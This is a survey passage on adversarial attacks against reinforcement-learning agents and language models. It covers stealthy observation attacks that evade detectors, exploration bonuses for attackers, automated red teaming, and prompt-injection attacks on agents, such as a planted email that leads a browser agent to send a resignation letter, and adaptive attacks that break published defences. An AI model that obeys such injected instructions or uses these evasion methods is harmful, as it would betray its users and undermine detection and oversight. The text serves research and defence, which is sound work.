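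Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attackers by reinforcement learning. They enforced the KL limit with a Lagrange multiplier and set a budget of 0.2 for the size of the error. The table gives the victim's return and, in brackets, the share of episodes that the detector flagged.

| Task | No attack | SA-RL style | Learned illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
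| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The learned attacks do less damage than the SA-RL-style attacks, but they still ruin the victim's performance, and the detector almost never flags them. In CartPole, stealth barely reduces the damage. In Hopper, the perfect attack leaves the victim with most of its return, so consistency alone doesn't guarantee harm.

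The case for calling the learned attacks undetectable is weaker than the theory suggests. The KL divergence between long sequences is very hard to estimate, so the program instead penalises the squared distance between each false observation and the one that the simulator predicts from the previous false observation and the victim's action. Franzmeyer and colleagues also set the limit in each task according to how sensitive their detector was, so they tested the detector on attackers adjusted to evade it. On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged about 3 per cent of normal episodes but no attacked ones, and across 1,000 episodes this lack of false alarms would itself be suspicious.

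#### What people noticed

In a study by Franzmeyer and colleagues, ten people marked 81 per cent of the videos of SA-RL-style attacks as suspicious, but only 32 per cent of those of illusory attacks. They marked 34 per cent of the unattacked videos as suspicious, so illusory attacks looked no stranger to them than normal operation.

The difference between 81 and 32 per cent is large enough to be convincing even in a small study. The similarity between 32 and 34 per cent is less informative, because a real difference of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed with so few participants. The CartPole videos lasted only ten frames, and participants wrongly suspected 37 per cent of the unattacked ones. People who watched for longer, or knew the system well, might judge more accurately.

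The attack also assumes that the victim has no other source of information. In the paper's model, the victim calculates its reward from the falsified observations, so it can't detect even a collapse in its actual reward. A second sensor that the attacker doesn't control could expose the attack immediately.

### Normal compared with what, and to whom?

All these methods depend on the choice of reference. Suppose the imitated player in rock-paper-scissors chooses paper 80 per cent of the time. An attacker that always plays paper provides 100-to-1 evidence only after about 21 rounds, which is longer than the penalised attacker lasted against a uniform reference. It also gives up none of its winnings. However, the reference can rule out the best attack altogether if the imitated player never uses an action that attack needs.

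An attacker that stays close to normal behaviour at every step can still be easy to detect over an episode, because evidence accumulates. A KL divergence of 0.01 is almost undetectable in a single step, but over 500 steps it adds up to 5, which is more than the 4.6 needed for odds of 100 to 1. Partial control has the same problem. An attacker with 1 per cent control acts at least once in more than 99 per cent of 500-step episodes.

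A sequence of actions can also be abnormal even if each action is normal on its own. A player who repeats rock, paper, scissors in order uses each move a third of the time. A detector that only counts moves would miss this, but one that looks at consecutive moves would find the pattern within a few rounds. Casper similarly notes that the insidious attackers' imitation reward covers only the choice of action in a given state, while a detector could also check which states the agent tends to visit.

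Many stealth tests examine one moment at a time. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* tested two detectors on 1,000 altered states from each attack, so its low detection rates apply to individual states. *CIVA* includes a version of the illusory attack as a baseline, but penalises each frame's distance from a predicted clean frame instead of limiting the whole sequence. This penalty may keep individual images plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that an episode has normal statistics.

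Whether an attack counts as stealthy can depend on what the operator monitors. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an attack stealthy if the team's task reward falls by no more than a tolerated amount, while the attacker tries to cause as many safety violations as possible. An operator who monitors only the reward would miss such an attack, but one who also records safety violations would see the damage.

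## Rewarding the attacker for exploring

The penalties in the StarCraft and imitation attacks constrain the attacker. A bonus in the same place in the objective can instead help it find weaknesses it would otherwise miss. An attacker trained with PPO normally explores by adding random noise to its actions, which rarely produces a reward if the attacker is rewarded only when the victim fails.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, address this problem with a method called IMAP. Their attacker maximises

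$$J(\pi) + \tau J_I(\pi)$$

where $J$ is its expected return, $J_I$ is the exploration bonus and $\tau$ is the bonus's weight. The attacker knows neither the victim's weights nor the reward the victim trained on. It learns only whether the victim succeeds, for example by running far enough or reaching a target. In single-agent tasks it falsifies the victim's observations within a fixed budget, as SA-RL does. In two-player games it controls the opponent.

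### Four bonuses

Let $d(s)$ be the share of time spent in state $s$ when the current attacker faces the victim. The *state coverage* bonus is the entropy of this distribution:

$$J_{SC} = -\sum_s d(s) \ln d(s)$$

The exploration bonus is highest when time is spread evenly over all states. In a maze, it rewards the attacker for making the victim wander over the whole map.

*Policy coverage* takes in the whole of training. If $d_i$ is the distribution under the attacker's $i$-th policy and $\rho = \sum_i d_i$, the bonus is

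$$J_{PC} = -\sum_s \rho(s) \ln \rho(s)$$

If the current policy rarely visits a state that earlier policies visited often, the state-coverage bonus for that state is high and the policy-coverage bonus is low.

The *risk* bonus draws the victim towards a chosen state $s^*$:

$$J_R = -\sum_s d(s)\, \lVert s_v - s^* \rVert$$

where $s_v$ is the victim's part of the state. Zheng and colleagues use the victim's starting state as $s^*$, because a victim that stays there has not done its task. In practice, then, this bonus has little to do with exploration and penalises the attacker when the victim makes progress.

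The *divergence* bonus compares actions instead of states. A second network, the mimic, learns to imitate the attacker's past policies, and the attacker earns more for departing from it:

$$J_D = \sum_s d(s)\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{mimic}}(\cdot \mid s)\right)$$

This is the KL penalty for unusual behaviour with its sign reversed, and with the attacker's own history as the reference.

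### Estimating how often states occur

A simulated robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so counting visits doesn't work. Zheng and colleagues use distances between states instead. They estimate

$$d(s) \approx \frac{1}{\lVert s - s_K \rVert}$$

where $s_K$ is the $K$-th nearest state in the recorded data. In a crowded region that neighbour is close, so the estimate is high. For state coverage, the program searches only the latest batch of data. For policy coverage, it searches every batch since training began, which means storing old states but not old policies.

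PPO needs a reward at each step, but entropy is a property of the whole distribution. The reward for each state is therefore the derivative of the entropy with respect to $d(s)$, which is $-\ln d(s) - 1$. With $d(s)$ estimated as inversely proportional to the distance from $s$ to its neighbour $s_K$, the reward is $\ln \lVert s - s_K \rVert$ plus a constant, so a state whose neighbour is ten times further away gets about 2.3 more. In $n$ dimensions the true density falls with the $n$-th power of the distance, but this only multiplies the logarithm by $n$, and adjusting the weight $\tau$ can compensate for that.

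A more serious limitation is that distance weights every part of the state equally, so an attacker can collect the bonus by moving into new positions that don't affect the victim.

### When the bonus gets in the way

Suppose one strategy makes the victim fail in 90 per cent of episodes and earns a bonus of 0.1, while another makes it fail in 60 per cent and earns 0.5. If $\tau = 1$, adding the failure rate to the weighted bonus gives totals of 1.0 and 1.1, so training favours the second strategy even though it makes the victim fail less often. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.5 changes the totals to 0.95 and 0.85, so training favours the first.

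To avoid tuning $\tau$ by hand, Zheng and colleagues require each new policy to attack at least as well as the last. They maximise $J(\pi) + J_I(\pi)$ subject to $J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_k)$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ on the constraint, the objective becomes $(1 + \lambda)J + J_I$ plus a constant. Dividing by $1 + \lambda$ gives the weight and its update:

$$\tau_k = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda_k}, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k - \eta\left(J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k)\right)$$

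Training starts with $\lambda = 0$, so the bonus has full weight. When the attack gets worse, $\lambda$ rises and the bonus's weight falls.

The update doesn't guarantee that the bonus's weight shrinks during training, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as doing so, with the attacker first exploring and then exploiting what it has found. If $\lambda$ stays nonnegative, as the derivation requires, its successive changes add up to $\eta$ times the gap between the attacker's current success rate and its best so far. An attacker matching its best success rate therefore has $\lambda = 0$ and the bonus at full weight. In the example above, an attacker that had settled on the 60 per cent strategy and never tried the other would keep the bonus at full weight.

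The step size $\eta$ determines how strongly the method reacts to a decline. With $\eta = 1$, a fall from 100 per cent success to zero only halves the bonus, while with $\eta = 50$ a fall of two percentage points halves it. The attack worked for values from 1 to 50, and larger values in that range worked better.

### Attacking hardened robots

The experiments cover 13 single-agent tasks and two games. Four of the tasks use Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, with 22 victims in total, most of them trained to resist attacks. The baseline is SA-RL, trained here on the same success signal as IMAP instead of the victim's own reward. A later section considers whether that was a fair test. At least one of the four bonuses did more damage than SA-RL to 15 of the 22 victims. The policy coverage bonus alone did more damage than SA-RL to 13, in several cases by a tiny margin.

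Zheng and colleagues reported that WocaR was the strongest defence. It estimates the lowest return that an attack within the budget could cause and trains the victim to raise it. The table shows the average returns of victims trained with WocaR.

| Robot | No attack | SA-RL | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 1,850 | 2,140 | 1,646 | 2,917 | 1,832 |
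| Walker2d | 4,156 | 2,871 | 3,178 | 2,874 | 2,740 | 2,859 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 4,257 | 3,734 | 4,026 | 4,782 | 4,759 |

With the best bonus for each robot, the attacker cuts the three robots' returns by 54, 34 and 38 per cent. The paper's abstract gives a range of 34 to 54 per cent for four tasks, but the results include WocaR victims for only three.

SA-RL does most of the damage without the bonus, cutting the same returns by 49, 31 and 29 per cent. On Walker2d the best bonus improves on SA-RL by 131 points, with a standard error of about 95 from the 300 test episodes, so the two may be equally good. The gains on Hopper and HalfCheetah are too large to come from the choice of test episodes, though they could depend on which training runs went well.

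A different bonus is best in each row, and the wrong one can be much worse than none. Against the Hopper, the risk bonus leaves the victim with over 1,000 points more than SA-RL does. A developer who tested a robot with one bonus and saw little damage would therefore know little about how much damage the others could do. Zheng and colleagues recommend starting with policy coverage, which does best on average, and then trying each of the others separately. They advise against combining bonuses because they may conflict.

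### Tasks with a single reward at the end

The remaining nine tasks reward the victim only for reaching a goal, so they are a better test of exploration. Without an attack, the victims score between 0.91 and 0.99. The table shows their scores under attack in six of these tasks. The last column gives the best result with the adaptive weight, along with the bonus that produced it.

| Task | SA-RL | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence | Adaptive weight |
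|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, cross a line | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.91 | 0.80 (risk) |
| HalfCheetah, cross a line | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.06 (state) |
| Humanoid, stand up | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.36 (policy) |
| Ant, U-shaped maze | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.19 (policy) |
| Ant, four rooms | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.22 (risk) |
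| Robot arm, reach a point | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.73 | 0.51 | −0.10 (policy) |

The gains here are much larger. SA-RL barely affects the Walker2d after 5 million training steps, while the risk bonus makes it fail almost every time after 500,000. Yet the same bonus achieves nothing against the HalfCheetah or the standing humanoid. Zheng and colleagues point out that walkers are easy to topple. The form of the bonus may also matter. It is a penalty at every step, and the attacker can avoid further penalties by making the Walker2d fall, which ends the episode early.

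The adaptive weight had mixed results. It improved on the best fixed-weight result in four of the nine tasks. With the risk bonus, it strengthened the attack in the four-room maze, lowering the victim's score from 0.74 to 0.22, but weakened it on Walker2d, where the victim's score rose from −0.04 to 0.80.

### The two games

In games, the coverage bonuses have two parts, one for the attacker's own states and one for the victim's. With policy coverage and the adaptive weight, the attacker won 83.91 per cent of episodes in You Shall Not Pass. The original attack by Gleave and colleagues won 59.64 per cent when Zheng and colleagues ran it, though Gleave and colleagues had reported 86 per cent for the best of five runs. In Kick and Defend, the win rate rose from 47.02 to 56.96 per cent.

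The benefit seems to come from the victim's part of the bonus, which rewards the attacker for pushing the victim into unfamiliar positions. When Zheng and colleagues gave that part zero weight in You Shall Not Pass, the attacker's win rate fell back to about 60 per cent, so finding new poses for the attacker itself apparently isn't useful.

The new blocker moves to intercept the runner and makes it fall, whereas the earlier one collapsed on the ground. This looks more like ordinary blocking, so the new blocker's higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean that it exploits a stranger flaw in the runner.

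### Learning a model of the victim

Other researchers have strengthened the attacker by giving it more information about its victim. A *surrogate model* is a network that the attacker trains to approximate some part of the victim it can't see, such as the victim's policy.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use two surrogates. One imitates the victim's policy, and the other predicts the victim's next observation. With both, the attacker can estimate how a different move would have changed what the victim sees and does next. An extra term in its objective has the same form as the bonus that Jiang and colleagues later used in critical states:

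$$\lVert \hat{a}_v - a_v \rVert - \lVert \hat{o}_v - o_v \rVert$$

Here $a_v$ and $o_v$ are the victim's recorded action and observation, and the hats mark the predictions for the different move. The weight on this term changes at every step and is higher when the victim's choice depends more on the inputs that the attacker controls. An explanation method estimates this dependence from the gradients of the imitated policy.

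In You Shall Not Pass, this attacker won about 60 per cent of episodes, compared with about 50 per cent for the original attack. The timing accounts for the gain, since the extra term brought no improvement with a constant weight, and the win rate dropped to about 40 per cent with randomly generated explanations. The method requires the attacker to see the victim's observations and actions.

Bui and colleagues use an imitation of the victim more directly, giving the attacker its prediction of the victim's next action as an additional input. In Sumo Humans the attacker's win rate was 73 per cent, twice the 36 per cent of the best earlier method they tested. In You Shall Not Pass the prediction didn't help, with 67 per cent against 68. Anticipating a tackle probably helps a wrestler more than anticipating a runner's next step helps a blocker.

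In *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) combine a surrogate with an exploration bonus. They measure novelty with two randomly initialised networks. One stays fixed, and the other learns to predict its output. The prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar inputs, is the attacker's bonus. Zheng and colleagues avoided this technique because such a predictor can forget what it has learned.

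Gong and colleagues mainly change the input to the two novelty networks. They train a surrogate network to estimate the victim's future reward, then use the output of one of its inner layers in place of the raw state. A state then counts as new only if it differs in ways that matter for the victim's future reward, which addresses the weakness of plain distances.

The clearest result is in Run To Goal Ants, a race between two four-legged robots. The baseline attacker won 3 per cent of games, plain curiosity raised this to 10 per cent, and the victim-aware version reached 27 per cent. Earlier attacks had done badly against ants, probably in part because they explored poorly. However, hiding the attacker from the victim hardly changed the outcome. The victim avoided defeat in 70 of 100 games when it could see the attacker and in 73 when it couldn't. The attacker may therefore be winning mostly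 by racing or obstructing well, not by confusing the victim.

### When one side's gain is not the other's loss

The original attack maximises only the attacker's reward. In a zero-sum game this also minimises the victim's, but many games give both players points for intermediate achievements or penalise both for a draw. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, therefore maximise the difference between the two expected returns,

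$$V_{\text{attacker}} - V_{\text{victim}}$$

The attacker needs access to the victim's rewards, but not to its observations or weights. In StarCraft II, where a player can collect reward without hurting its opponent, this method's win rate was 98 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the original attack. In a strictly zero-sum game, the attacker's return minus the victim's is twice the attacker's own return, so the two methods have the same best policy.

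The new objective also changes the value of a draw. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss or a draw is worth −1. An attacker that counts only its own reward gains nothing by turning a loss into a draw. If the victim's reward is subtracted from the attacker's, a loss is worth −2, a draw 0 and a win 2. In Sumo Ants, where a fall before any contact counts as a draw, Guo and colleagues' attacker learned to jump to the ground on purpose. It won or drew about 88 per cent of games, but nearly all of these were draws, which it got by exploiting the rule about falls rather than a weakness in the victim.

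### Reading the victim's internal state

A developer testing its own system doesn't need a surrogate, because it can look inside the victim. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) tried this in the simulated football game that Casper had used for the imitation attacks. Their attacker still acted only as an opponent, but at each step it also received information from the victim's network. They compared a black-box attacker with three versions that were given different information. The first received the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of its own future reward, the second received the activations in the network's last hidden layer, and the third received all of these.

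The action probabilities tell the attacker what the victim is likely to do next. The victim's reward estimate helps the attacker learn to estimate its own reward, since what is good for the victim is bad for the attacker. Activations carry richer information about how the victim represents the game, and they were the most useful. Across 20 victims, attackers that could read the activations did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box attacker did after 50 million, and they performed better by the end of training.

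Most outsiders are unlikely to have this access, although an attacker could have it if the system is open source. Casper and colleagues see their method, like PA-AD, mainly as a tool for developers.

### More recent methods

Like PA-AD, the attacker in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has white-box access to the victim and falsifies its observations. It learns to shift the victim's policy as far as possible while keeping each change within a size limit.

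Two other methods from 2025 deal with scarce rewards by supplying more detailed ones. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains an attacker that is neither the victim's opponent nor its teammate. A model estimates the attacker's rewards from the ways the victim's mission can fail, so training doesn't require access to the victim's reward.

Jiang and colleagues used a language model to write the attacker's reward, and needed only four rounds of four candidate rewards each. In You Shall Not Pass, training with the written reward alone produced a win rate of 80 per cent, and further training on critical states raised it to 85. Their runs of the original attack and of Guo and colleagues' method reached 51 and 74 per cent. The 85 per cent is slightly above IMAP's 83.91, but the two figures don't show which method is stronger, because Jiang and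 colleagues did not test IMAP and their version of the original attack was weaker than the one Zheng and colleagues ran.

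## Language models as the frozen victim

Developers can test a language model in much the same way. An attacker model writes a prompt, the frozen victim answers it, and a program gives the answer a high score if it contains a failure such as an insult or a leaked password. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to write high-scoring prompts. Testers call this kind of search for failures *red teaming*.

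### Prompts as actions

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), Chen, Zhang and Tramer use this to write the attacker's problem as an MDP. The state is the attacker's task plus the tokens it has written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The only reward comes at the end of the episode.

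When an episode is a single exchange, the victim acts once, after the attacker's last token. It gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_v(y \mid x)$, and the scoring program returns $R(y)$. The attacker's expected reward is

$$r_\alpha(x) = \sum_y \pi_v(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

The victim's probabilities affect only the reward, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the whole prompt can be treated as one action in a game with a single state. The difficulty is that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different 20-token prompts. The attacker therefore normally starts from a trained language model, which already produces readable text, instead of from random weights.

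In a longer conversation, the victim's replies become part of the state, so the transitions depend on the victim, as they did in the robot games.

### Keeping prompts fluent and varied

An attacker trained only on $R$ may drift into gibberish that happens to get a high score, or repeat one successful prompt forever. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, add terms to the objective against both problems:

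$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda_E H(\pi) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathbb{E}\left[B_i(x)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original language model, $H$ is the entropy of the attacker's prompts, and each $B_i$ is a bonus for novelty.

The KL penalty is the same one used in the imitation attacks, with ordinary text as the reference. Suppose it is the only extra term, $R$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\beta = 0.1$. By the formula for the best penalised policy, no prompt can become more than $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as it was in the original model. A garbled string that fools the classifier, but that the original model would write once in $10^{20}$ attempts, therefore remains very unlikely. The penalty gives only partial protection against a faulty classifier, because the attacker can still produce fluent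 questions that fool it.

The entropy bonus rewards randomness in the current policy, but a random policy can still keep repeating prompts the attacker has already tried. The novelty bonuses compare each prompt with all those written earlier in training, as the policy coverage bonus did with a robot's states. Hong and colleagues use one bonus for prompts that share few word sequences with earlier ones and another for prompts that differ in meaning. They measure meaning with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a network assigns to sentences so that similar sentences get similar lists.

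### Early attackers and the collapse onto one prompt

Perez, Huang and colleagues showed how severe the collapse can be in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Their victim was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker also started from Gopher. A smaller classifier judged whether each reply was offensive. Without further training, the attacker wrote 500,000 questions, of which 3.7 per cent drew offensive replies.

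Reinforcement learning raised the attacker's success rate to over 40 per cent at the lowest KL weight tested, but 78 per cent of the questions then contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often worked. With a higher KL weight, the questions were about as varied and successful as those written by paid human testers.

Hong and colleagues found that raising the KL weight alone makes prompts more varied but less effective. Their novelty bonuses increased variety without this loss. The bonuses also increased the number of successful prompts against two chatbots trained to follow instructions, presumably because the attacker explored more. An attacker with 137 million parameters found 196 prompts that drew replies classed as toxic from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2-chat, which had scored 0 per cent on a fixed set of test prompts.

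That number needs some caution because most of the four replies that Hong and colleagues print in their main text are merely odd. In one, the model tells the user that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier gives this a 94 per cent probability of being toxic. In another, the model denies that college football is a real activity. Only the reply that a Chinese cook has no personal life seems plausibly offensive. The prompts are all readable, so the odd replies look like classifier errors on fluent text, which a KL penalty can't prevent.

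Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make attacks more varied by giving the attacker varied instructions. A language model first writes thousands of different goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging success. The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal and receives a higher reward for attempts that differ in style from its earlier ones. To measure style, the program removes the part of each attempt's embedding that reflects the goal.

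Beutel and colleagues multiply the rewards for success, variety, brevity and closeness to an example prompt. If the rewards were added, an attacker could give up on variety and still score well, but multiplying them makes the total very low when the value for either success or variety is very low.

The attackers were much smaller models than the victim, GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows results from the test where the attackers tried to draw out unsafe replies, averaged over three training runs.

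| Attacker | Success rate | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning, success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Curiosity bonuses | 69% | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, repeated attempts, style bonus | 79% | 0.48 |

The last attacker succeeds somewhat less often than the one trained on success alone, but its attacks are nearly ten times as varied. However, these success rates come from a general moderation classifier. When Beutel and colleagues instead measured whether the reply met the assigned goal, the attackers trained with repeated attempts succeeded only 3 per cent of the time, and the single-attempt version 15 per cent. The attackers had learned to elicit unsafe replies largely regardless of the assigned goal.

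### Hijacking agents

Since 2025, much of this research has moved from eliciting offensive replies to *prompt injection*. An agent that reads email or web pages for a user may obey text that the attacker has written in them, such as an instruction to forward private files. As in the attacks on robot sensors, the attacker controls part of what the victim observes, but it can place a sentence in an email without breaking into the agent's software.

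The reward can also be more objective, because a program can check whether the agent sent the money or deleted the file without judging tone. But an untrained attacker almost never earns this reward. *PISmith* (2026) describes training an attacker with a reward of 1 if the victim carries out the injected task and 0 otherwise, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO. GRPO has the attacker write a group of prompts for the same task, then computes each prompt's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. If every prompt in the group fails, all the advantages are zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group. With groups of eight and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, more than 99 per cent of groups would contain no successful prompt.

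Researchers have found several ways around this. Chen, Zhang and Tramer train a separate scorer to compare candidate injections, so the attacker can improve before its first success. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) shows the attacker its best earlier attempt at each task and encourages it to do better.

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, built an attacker called RL-Hammer to test defences that had resisted fixed attacks. According to Promptfoo, it needs no examples of successful attacks to start from, and its techniques include removing the KL penalty. This is reasonable when only unusual prompts get past the defence, because the penalty would steer the attacker away from them. It is also less risky when a program checks the agent's actions, because gibberish can't easily pass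 a check for a completed bank transfer, for example.

*Learning to Inject* also rewards the attacker when the agent still completes the user's original task. A user who gets the expected result has less reason to suspect anything, so this reward works somewhat like a stealth penalty. But measuring it requires more access, because an outsider may notice that a payment has arrived but usually can't tell whether the user's own request succeeded.

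In *David vs. Goliath*, Kachman (2026) trained an attacker that has no tools and can only talk to an agent that has them. On the hardest held-out tasks, it made an agent based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model misuse its tools in 67.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 1.7 per cent for the baseline. The attacker learned to write short texts that read like instructions, although it could have used a long conversation to persuade the agent. It also succeeded in 56.0 per cent of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without further training, so an attacker trained against an open model can work against a closed one, as it did in Go.

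### Defences that failed once the attacker adapted

Many papers on defences test them with a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods that could adapt to each one. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The reinforcement learning attacker is a language model that proposes prompts, receives their scores and updates its weights with GRPO. The search attacker keeps its weights fixed and evolves a population of prompts. The table shows some of the results.

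| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on generated attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on generated attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on generated attacks | Search | 96% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Search | Over 95% |
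| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | Search | 76% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Search | 71% |

Fixed attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time against Meta SecAlign and as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting. The attack success rate against MELON rose to 95 per cent when the attacker knew how the defence worked.

The results are strong evidence against relying on fixed test sets, but much weaker evidence on whether reinforcement learning is the best way to attack. Nasr and colleagues chose whichever method they thought would work against each defence, and the benchmarks differed, so the results can't be used to rank either the attacks or the defences. They also gave the attacker a lot of computing power and did not try to measure the minimum needed, so a defence they broke may still be useful if breaking it requires that much computing power.

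People also remain hard to beat as attackers. In a competition with more than 500 participants, humans together broke every scenario in a selected comparison, while the search attack broke 69 per cent. Hundreds of people have an advantage over one algorithm, but developers still have to worry about any attacker who succeeds.

Some newer defence papers include a trained attacker. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* trains a new attacker against each version of the model, with and without the defence, then tests each attacker on 108 held-out tasks with eight attempts per task. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a case in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ignored a fixed injected request for a bank transfer, both with and without the paper's defence. After 20 rounds of training, RL-Hammer made the undefended model send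 the transfer, but not the defended one. The fixed request could not have revealed this difference. This is only one example, and more training might have broken the defended model too.

### OpenAI's browser agent

In December 2025, OpenAI reported using such an attacker on its Atlas browser agent, which can click, type and read email on a user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the attacker can test an injection before submitting it. A simulator runs the victim on the proposed text and returns the victim's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the text and tries again, several times if necessary.

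This attacker sees the victim's reasoning, which outsiders never do, so it has an advantage over the people it stands in for. That advantage helps a developer find weaknesses before outsiders do, but it means that a successful attack in the simulator is not a direct estimate of the danger from outsiders.

In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. When the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's boss a resignation letter instead. According to OpenAI, other attacks got the agent to carry out harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that its human testers had not found.

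OpenAI then trained the agent against the new attacks and released the updated version to all Atlas users. The report gives no success rates from before or after the update. A spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. The report is good evidence that the method finds real weaknesses in a product, but not that the update worked.

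### GPT-Red and a victim that keeps changing

In July 2026, OpenAI published figures for a much larger attacker. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker from GPT-5.5, using about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. GPT-Red is usually allowed to change only one thing the victim reads, such as a search result or a file. It can query the victim a limited number of times before submitting an attack, and it receives no reward for an attack that breaks the rules.

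The victims were not frozen for most of this work. GPT-Red trained alongside a varied group of defender models, which earned rewards for both resisting the attack and completing the user's task. If they had only needed to resist the attack, they could have earned rewards by refusing every request.

Wallace and colleagues also tried training the attacker alone. It became good at beating the defender it had trained against but did worse against others, and was more likely to settle on a few strategies. Training both sides with only one defender often led to the same collapse onto a few strategies. Using many defenders helped, even when they were frozen. In an early run against nine frozen models, attacks that worked on one model often failed on the rest, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weakness. A varied set of victims can therefore partly replace a novelty bonus.

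A success rate measured during training is hard to interpret when the victim is also changing. The rate falls when the victim learns to resist a strategy and rises when the attacker finds a new one, so a flat rate could mean that both are improving or that neither is. Wallace and colleagues therefore saved copies of both models during training and tested attackers against victims from other stages. Later attackers beat nearly all the saved victims more often than earlier attackers did, which suggests that the attackers were improving rather than cycling through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors.

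An outside tester has a related problem if a company updates its model during the test. Rewards from before and after the update come from two different victims, and if an attack stops working, the cause may be a new defence or just some other change to the model. The tester needs a fixed version to tell which.

#### How strong is the attacker?

For evaluation, GPT-Red attacked finished models. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of a set of scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13 per cent for human testers, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). Training as an attacker explains only part of this gap. GPT-5.5, which had no such special training, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could query the victim first.

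GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel a customer's order. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found injections that copy themselves into an agent's emails and files, though only in simulation (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*).

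#### How robust is the retrained model?

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to the announcement, the new model fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections, where the attack is in the chat itself. One family of attacks imitates the victim's reasoning so that the victim treats the injected text as its own. These attacks succeeded about 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 and now succeed less than 10 per cent of the time.

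GPT-5.6 did worse on other tests in the paper. It resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of attacks in tests on attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of training. The failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower, because OpenAI deliberately reserved the strongest attacks for part of this test and some of the failures are grading errors. Still, the 0.05 per cent failure rate clearly does not apply to every kind of injection.

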